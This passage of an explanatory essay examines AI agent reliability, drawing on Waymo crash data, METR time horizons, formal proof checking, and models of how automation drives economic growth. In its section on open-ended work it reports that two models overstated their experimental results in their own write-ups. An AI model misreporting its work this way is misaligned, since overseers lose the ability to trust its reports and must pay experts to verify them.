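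Repairs don't always work either. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a software fix.

The worst errors are also the hardest to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet beats that rate would take 214 to 272 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash, even if somebody else caused it, would raise the requirement to about 340 to 430 million miles. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average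 driver (*Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*). The fleet has since grown, so the time needed is now much shorter. But a large software change or a new kind of road weakens the old evidence, and most firms with an AI agent will never have records on anything like this scale.

Liability can raise the required success rate further. If customers, courts or newspapers treat an agent's mistake as ten times worse for the firm than an employee's, L is 10,000 for the agent and still 1,000 for the person. In the first example, the agent then needs a success rate of 90 percent instead of 48 if the check catches nine errors in ten. If the check catches none, the agent needs 98.9 percent, which is better than the person's 98. Given its own costs, the firm is sensible to keep using people who make more mistakes than the agent would, but this can be bad for everybody else. On the city streets where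 Waymo has a record, people have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do.

Firms sometimes hope to avoid the choice by keeping a person to watch the agent. But IIHS notes that people who supervise partly automated driving get tired from the monotony, and many trust the system too much. If the same happens in offices, d will fall as the agent improves, because checkers read less carefully after a long run of good results.

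### Comparing the agent with the whole human process

When several people work on a product in turn, each may notice earlier mistakes. Someone typing up a contract may see that the date is impossible, although nobody asked them to check dates. Handing the whole chain to an AI agent removes that person's informal checking along with their typing, and a list of the job's tasks would not include the checking. In O-ring terms, the human process had some built-in backup, and the chain that replaces it may have none.

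Suppose four people each do one step and get it right 95 percent of the time. If nobody notices anyone else's errors, the product comes out right 81 percent of the time. If each person also spots and fixes half of the remaining errors from earlier steps, it comes out right 91 percent of the time. An agent that does all four steps at 95 percent each, and repairs nothing, gets the product right only 81 percent of the time. To match the group, it needs 97.6 percent per step, or about half the people's error rate. A firm that tested the agent against each worker separately would wrongly conclude that it was ready.

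The comparison can be unfair to the agent too, because firms seldom know how often their own people make mistakes. According to IIHS, drivers don't report about half of all crashes, while driverless-car companies have strong reasons to report every one. The institute judged that only 22 percent of the 736 driverless crashes it examined would probably have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. An office has the same problem if it counts all of an agent's mistakes but only the human ones that customers complained about. Suppose the person in the first example really fails 4 percent of the time and the firm has noticed only half of those failures. At a loss of 100,000, with a check that catches nine errors in ten, the agent then needs to be 70 percent reliable rather than 82.

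Which people the agent is compared with also matters. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers, because those are the drivers its cars would replace. It has also tested them against a model of a sober, always attentive driver, which is a harder standard. For a firm deciding on a handover, the right comparison is the process it would run without the agent, including the work people do when they are tired.

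## How reliable AI agents are now

Firms have no published estimate of how likely an AI agent is to complete their own chain of tasks correctly. The closest substitute is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit evaluator METR, proposed it to express what AI can do in units of human work.

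### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests an agent on more than a hundred automatically scored tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it also pays skilled professionals to do the same work, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent usually tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to predict the agent's success rate from the length of the task. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

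A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, not to how long the agent works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays to do the tasks start with little background, like new hires. An employee who knows the project might do a "27-hour" task in much less time, so the figure overstates how much of that employee's work the agent can do.

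Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. The longest such tasks took about an hour in March 2025, and that length now doubles about every 3.6 months. The researchers added new, harder tasks to measure this because the old ones had become too easy for the best models.

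The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true horizon of today's best models could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

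### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Most firms need an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. He showed that METR's data at the time fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the formula for compounding errors in a chain, with minutes in place of steps. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

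0.5^(t ÷ H)

With H at 27 hours, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 hours, 95 percent on tasks of 2 hours, and 99 percent on tasks of about 23 minutes.

METR's 80 percent horizons have been much shorter than this conversion predicts. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80 percent. In early 2026 the longest 50 percent horizon was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put the longest 80 percent horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. A constant failure rate would have given nearly 4 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns that the 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours would have implied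 an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 42 minutes, which is longer than METR's figure.

The curve that METR fits has a different shape from Ord's. It can be written as

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81, and the early-2026 figures imply about 0.59. The table applies each shape to today's 27 hours.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | GPT-5's curve | Early-2026 curve |
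|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 95% | 2.0 hours | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | under a minute |

The last two columns are extrapolations, since the curve for the newest models may have yet another shape. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. Judging by the table, Ord's conversion probably gives too long a task for a firm that needs 99 percent reliability, and perhaps far too long.

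The curve is flatter than Ord's because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that on the tasks closest to GPT-5's horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance of success on every run, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3 percent of the time.

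This is good news for a firm that often repeats one job. The job may be among the third that the agent always gets right, and the published horizon would then badly understate what the agent can do on it. The firm can find out only by testing, though, and six successes in a row would make it 90 percent confident only that the agent succeeds more than 68 percent of the time. If the job is among the third that the agent always fails, retrying won't help.

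A constant failure rate also fits short tasks badly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming any particular relation between human time and difficulty. The study found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes.

So splitting work into smaller pieces may not make an agent more reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of 30-minute tasks. Under a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 99.7 percent of 2-minute tasks, and would complete fifteen in a row 95 percent of the time. But if it also succeeds on only 95 percent of 2-minute tasks, it would complete fifteen in a row only 46 percent of the time.

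### The same agents on real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports their success rates. Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed.

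These rates also don't fit a constant failure rate. If we treat the two groups as tasks of three and six hours, an agent with a 46 percent success rate on the first should have a 21 percent rate on the second, but the actual rate is 35 percent. A curve of the shape METR uses, drawn through both points, has a 50 percent horizon of about 2.4 hours, less than a tenth of 27 hours, and an 80 percent horizon of about 17 minutes.

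*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar estimate. Its comparisons imply 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while a projection from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours. The influential charts measure something else, so Naam goes too far in calling them wrong, but a firm that used them to choose which tasks to give AI agents would be badly misled.

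Naam considers the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's two success rates would also fit a model in which 40 percent of tasks fail whatever their length, and the agent fails on the rest at a constant rate of about 9 percent an hour. Under that model, shortening tasks could not raise the success rate to 80 percent. Two figures are too few to show whether this model is right or whether failure depends only on task length. Shorter tasks help if failure depends only on length, but if some tasks are impossible, the firm has to learn which ones not to delegate.

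AI agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A chain with one task of each kind would succeed about 20 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

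OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily anyway. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth per day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This fits the handover rule, under which an agent that often fails can still be worth using if each attempt costs little and somebody can recognise a failure. The researchers can usually recognise one, unlike many customers of an accountant or a lawyer.

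Outside the AI companies, the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Getting it right every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks does not show how the errors are spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that some model had answered wrongly. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the five averaged 86 percent.

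If a model always failed the same 3 percent of questions, it would score 97 percent on both measures. The drop to 86 percent means that the errors are spread over many more questions, most of which the model gets right on most tries. We would expect about the same drop if the five tries were independent and each had a 97 percent chance of success.

Majority voting removes only errors that appear in some repeats of the same question but not others. An error triggered by a particular wording or layout is likely to appear in every repeat. A firm that tests its agent on one invoice of each kind may therefore see no mistakes, then find some in every kind once real invoices arrive.

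The questions may also understate how well the models would do on office documents. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Each bears on a different part of the handover decision. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, which determines whether a retry can help. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when somebody rewords the instructions or a tool stops working. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it does, a firm can send the doubtful cases to a person. Safety is how much harm its failures do, which is L in the handover rule.

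Rabanser and colleagues measured these dimensions with twelve metrics on 14 models and two benchmarks, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A high score on one dimension does not make an agent reliable, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The models they tested are now several generations old.

Whether reliability still lags capability is less clear. METR says that its 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same of higher success rates. But between GPT-5 and the best results of early 2026, the 50 percent horizon grew more than fivefold and the 80 percent horizon less than threefold. Wide margins of error and changes METR made to its task suite and method over the same months may explain part of the difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*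 (2026) notes that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier ones by less. Reliability is improving quickly either way. The evidence suggests that it is improving more slowly than the 50 percent horizon, but how much more slowly is unclear.

### Work that nobody can check cheaply

To measure any of these success rates, somebody has to know which attempts succeeded. In open-ended work, the agent's own account of what it did is often the easiest thing to check, and that account can be wrong.

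In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

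The overstated results are a bigger problem for a firm than the methods' failure. If the models' reports had shown that the methods barely worked, a manager could have dropped both after a few minutes of reading. Because the reports made the methods look better than they were, the manager has to rerun the experiments, which costs money and requires an expert.

In the earlier example, where a person does the job for 100, an agent that succeeds 15 percent of the time is good enough if a check costing 10 catches 99 of every 100 errors. If catching that many errors means redoing part of the work at a cost of 60, the agent needs to succeed 54 percent of the time.

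In other tests of open-ended work, agents have done the engineering well but used poor judgment about what to do with it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR (2026) saw the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

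METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on judgment tasks too, and METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

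For now, people's advantage over agents lies mostly in deciding what is worth doing and judging whether the result is good. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment, and when they sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. They said agents had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last.

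### Chains that a machine checks

People have already given AI agents chains of work that would take a person far longer than 27 hours, in fields where a computer can check every step. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program accepts each line only if it follows from what came before. The agent can then fail any number of times without spoiling the proof, because the program rejects every wrong step.

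When a check catches every error, handing a task to the agent is worthwhile if the agent's success rate exceeds the cost of one attempt and its check divided by the cost of using a person. With the earlier figures of 11 and 120, that threshold is about 9 percent.

The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Without a checker, an agent would have had to make fewer than about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting them all right. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

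People did three things that the Lean proof checker could not. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other mathematicians ran their own checks. Somebody also had to make sure that the statement proved in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written. That last task is much smaller than the proof, because the statement is only a few lines long.

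Ordinary written proofs lack this protection. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. The withdrawals were an O-ring failure, and a proof checker rejects sign errors within an argument.

Formal proof can also check software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, after patching bugs in some of them. Such proofs used to take years. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

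The human part is harder here than in mathematics because nobody has agreed in advance what a program should do. One of the project's results shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error when they run one thread at a time, on one family of chips, with inputs up to a set size. This guarantees nothing for a company whose product runs many threads at once, and only somebody who knows the product can tell whether that matters.

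Few business processes have a checker like Lean, but many include steps that a program can test. Payroll software can confirm that every payslip adds up and that the total matches the bank transfer, so a firm could give those steps even to an agent that often fails. The software cannot test whether each employee worked the hours on the timesheet, so a person still has to ask the supervisor.

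## Weak links in the whole economy

Suppose software did every payroll calculation in the country correctly and at no cost. Employers would save money, but total output would barely grow, because calculating payroll is a small part of the cost of almost everything. Some economists use this reasoning to explain why output might grow slowly even if AI improves quickly.

Economic history gives a reason to expect weak links to limit growth from AI. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. In a talk in May 2026, he raised the pessimistic possibility that the great inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that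 AI will do the same for a while.

### The task model

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a fixed list of tasks. They combine the tasks using the generalised average from Jones's earlier work, with σ below one, so the scarcest tasks limit total output.

Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

amount of the task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × labour

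A firm uses a machine or a person for a task, whichever costs less per unit. If a machine does ten units an hour and rents for $20 an hour, each unit costs $2. If a person does twelve units an hour for $30, each unit costs $2.50, so the firm uses the machine.

A better computer raises productivity only in the tasks that computers already do. It doesn't make people better at the remaining tasks, though it can raise their pay by making the output of the automated tasks more plentiful. New inventions don't add tasks either. People once tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, and Jones and Tonetti count all three as ways of doing the same task.

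### What free tasks would add

Suppose machines make some tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks account for a share s of today's costs. In this kind of average, output raised to the power −(1 − σ)/σ equals a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of costs. The power is negative, so a task with unlimited quantity adds nothing to the sum. Making the tasks free shrinks the sum from 1 to 1 − s, and converting back to output gives a gain by a factor of

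(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

This assumes that the quantities of the other tasks stay fixed. If the people who did the free tasks move to the others and do them equally well, the economy concentrates all its labour on the remaining 1 − s of the work. The quantity of each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the gain becomes

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, reducing 5 percent of costs to zero raises output by about 5 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. The table gives the gains for larger and smaller shares.

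| Share of costs made free | σ = 0.3, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.3, labour moves | σ = 0.5, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.5, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 0.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| One third | 19% | 78% | 50% | 125% |
| Half | 35% | 169% | 100% | 300% |

Jones and Tonetti use the first formula for their examples. Making software free raises GDP by about 2 percent at most, and making cognitive work free raises it by less than a fifth if that work is a third of GDP. The choice of formula matters little for software, but for half the economy it matters more than the value of σ.

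Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. The first formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2. If the freed labour moved to other work, the gain would be 138 percent. The post also predicts that the change will take a few decades, which is long enough for many people to change occupation and for new workers to train for different ones. Over thirty years, a 19 percent gain would add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and a 138 percent gain would add 2.9, more than doubling the historical rate. The actual gain is probably between the two, since a fifty-year-old accountant, for example, is unlikely to become a good electrician. The case for modest effects is much stronger for the first ten years than for the next twenty.

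By the same arithmetic, damaging a task hurts output more than improving it helps. With ten equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, making one of them unlimited raises output by 11 percent, but cutting it to a tenth of its old level lowers output by 47 percent. Jones argues that weak links may therefore delay AI's benefits while speeding up its risks. For example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system.

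### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much automation has contributed to growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. They split it into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks, plus anything else that raises or lowers productivity. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, it was about −0.1 percent a year (1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6). A baseline near zero is less surprising given that it leaves out the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics count separately. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better than one from 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

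To estimate what automation contributed, they freeze the list of automated tasks at 1950 and let machines keep improving only at those tasks. The tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income in 2023 falls from 42 percent to almost nothing, and the second part of the formula disappears with it. This removes at least 87 percent of productivity growth after 1950. The same freeze removes 28 percent in farming.

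How much automation has contributed to growth depends on whether the count includes gains made after a firm switches to a machine. A firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine's productivity grows faster than the worker's. At a gap of 3.6 percentage points a year, the machine becomes twice as productive relative to the worker in about twenty years. Balsinde's summary of Jones and Tonetti's February 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts automation's contribution at around half of growth.

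The 87 percent figure deserves caution because it depends on the paper's key assumption that the tasks firms automate at any time use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms had instead automated tasks that took little labour, the method would overstate automation's contribution.

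No official statistic records when each task was automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, then to estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They averaged the answers with equal weights. By this measure, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

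Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and it shows signs of haste. The printed instructions for the motor vehicle industry refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task. If the true automation rate were half of the tool's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error, but repetition won't reveal a mistake that the tool makes every time.

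### Two simulations of the future

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Research uses some of the economy's output to produce ideas, which improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

They run this loop at two speeds. In the version they call a continuation of historical patterns, machines improve as they have across private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes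 infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations leave out land and energy, so in practice an infinite income means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two paths as extremes and expect the outcome to be a mixture of them. Neither is a forecast that starts from today's economy. The fast path starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, a rate the US economy has not come close to sustaining since.

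These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and the estimates have changed between versions. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest, compared with at least 3 in March. In Jones's May talk, the slow path had hardly changed, but growth on the fast path reached 13 percent.

The slow path is close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, Φ. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Approximately,

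Φ = (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of total output

With σ at 0.3, this gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1, for private business and about 2 for computers. The exact values are 0.95 and 2.06. Even the slow economy would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition.

### Objections to the slow path

Firms may learn to do without scarce tasks, which would raise σ, but Jones and Tonetti keep σ fixed at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, so they are an upper limit on σ. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. Such a fall is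 expected when σ is below one, because an input's share of income shrinks as the input becomes more plentiful.

Their own data don't determine σ, though, because they are compatible with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Freezing automation would have eliminated 57 percent of growth at σ = 0.1, 87 percent at 0.3 and 134 percent at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen in the last case.

A higher σ matters less for the next few decades than one might expect. At 0.5, the formula for Φ gives 1.3 for private business, so growth would eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule for the number of years until then, 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × the initial growth rate). With 2 percent initial growth, it gives 167 years. The rule is crude, since it gives 23 years for the computer calibration and the full simulation takes about 40. But its error would have to be very large for the explosion to come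 before 2050.

Speeding up automation changes the near future much more. This is the main argument of Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed another of Jones's talks. The blogger accepts the model but expects faster automation. On this view, once people no longer do the scarce tasks, it doesn't matter how much human labour slows the rest. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks likely to need people for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the fastest scenario of a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, with σ at 0.2, growth reaches 13 percent by then.

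The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. For cognitive tasks, the blogger points to the rapid growth in METR's time horizons, then claims that the pattern extends to physical work. The evidence for that extension is thinner, consisting largely of progress in robot dexterity and a judgment that the remaining obstacles are ordinary engineering. Jones's counterexample is the driverless car, which has taken more than twenty years since DARPA's 2005 race for such vehicles. One slow case doesn't settle the matter, but cars could handle most driving long before firms could let them drive unsupervised, and a robot in a kindergarten would have less room for error than a car on a city street.

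The data economist Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model, ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them up. This seems right, because a scarce task takes a growing share of spending, which makes a machine that can do it more valuable. Aiming research this way would automate the last tasks sooner, though some of them are last because decades of research have failed to automate them.

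Coey also argues that the model leaves out AI that improves itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge work, including a paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, on how automating both goods and research could make growth explode. A feedback loop within AI research could run very fast, but it would raise total output substantially only if the better AI then took over tasks that people do now, because the free-task formula caps the gain from unlimited AI research.

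History may also be a poor guide to how research works with AI. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on earlier studies, that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and they set the parameter for this, φ, to −2. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose to −1, Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and the slow path would become explosive. By the rough rule, the explosion would still be more than a century away.

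Coey also suggests counting AI agents as digital workers and letting people and machines work on a task together. Counting agents as workers would change the model less than it seems to, because capital in the model can already replace labour perfectly within a task, and an AI agent is a kind of capital. The effect of agents depends on how many tasks they can do and how soon. The lack of collaboration between people and machines is a real gap in the model. If better machines also helped people do the scarce tasks faster, those tasks would hold back output less, and growth could speed up without anybody losing a task. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

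### Who earns the return on scarce tasks

When σ is below one, a larger share of income goes to whatever is scarce. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an economy has two equally important tasks, one done by machines and the other by a fixed amount of human labor.

| Amount of the machine task | Output | Paid to people | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 80% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |

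Better machines make the machine task cheap, so customers spend most of their money on the human one, which raises labour's share of income. Automating more tasks lowers that share, because capital then earns the income from tasks that labour used to do. In Jones and Tonetti's figures the two effects have nearly cancelled. Machines' share of private business tasks rose from 33 to 81 percent between 1950 and 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

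In the long run, how income is divided between capital and labour depends on who does the last few tasks. In the simulations, capital's share of income goes to 100 percent if machines eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, capital's share falls to zero and labour earns all the income, even though machines do nearly all the work. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, capital's share stays a little above a third. On the slow path, all three futures look the same for about 75 years, so we cannot tell from today's labour share which one is coming. Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them. Jones mentions music, art and sport as examples.

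Benjamin Jones (2026) makes a similar case, based on falling prices and bottlenecks, in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. He starts with an example that seems to count against it. The payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. Pay can rise elsewhere despite such cuts if customers spend what they save on goods and services that still need people.

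In the simulations, every worker is equally good at every task, so anyone can move to the scarce ones. Real workers often can't, so labour's share could be high while the income went to the minority who can do the last tasks.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn from data that production generates. In the model, stronger complementarity between tasks raises wages if machines' abilities are held fixed. Over time, however, it hurts wages, because the economy needs more of the tasks that machines are bad at, and doing those tasks produces the data to automate them. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. If capital growth is left out, the human share of tasks shrinks only slowly, since some work stays cheaper to do with people than with expensive computing power. With capital growth included, output explodes, but wages still stagnate in the long run.

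### Wages once machines can do everything

If machines could do every task for less than people now earn for it, there would be no human weak links left. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory alone doesn't imply that wages would then collapse, though many people assume they would. Full automation greatly increases output and greatly reduces labour's share of it, so wages could rise or fall.

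The table shows three simple economies with one worker and a growing stock of machines. In one, output is (√machines + √labour)², so people remain slightly useful alongside machines. In another, output is machines plus labour, so a machine replaces a person perfectly. In the third, output is the square root of machines plus labour, because land is fixed and extra machines and workers crowd it. Wages are indexed to 100 at one machine, and labour's share of output is in brackets.

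| Machines per person | People slightly useful alongside machines | Perfect replacement | Perfect replacement, fixed land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 100 (25%) |
| 4 | 150 (33%) | 100 (20%) | 63 (10%) |
| 100 | 550 (9%) | 100 (1%) | 14 (0.5%) |

Labour's share collapses in all three economies, but the wage rises more than fivefold in one, is unchanged in another and falls by 86 percent in the third. The common intuition that nobody will pay a good wage when a robot does the work for a few cents of electricity fits only the economy with fixed land. In the other two, electricity becomes very valuable because it can produce so much. Trammell thinks crowding is weak at present, since landowners and other owners of natural resources receive a fairly small part of total income. It could become strong if machines multiplied enough. Conversable Economist and Bayesian Investor,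 who disagree about nearly everything else, both expect physical limits such as land or energy to remain.

Even with perfect replacement and no crowding, it is unclear where wages settle. Trammell compares robots to immigrants. If the population doubles and the stock of tools doubles too, wages don't change. A person can then earn about as much as it costs to rent a robot that does the same work. That wage is high if robots take a lot of capital to build and low if they are cheap.

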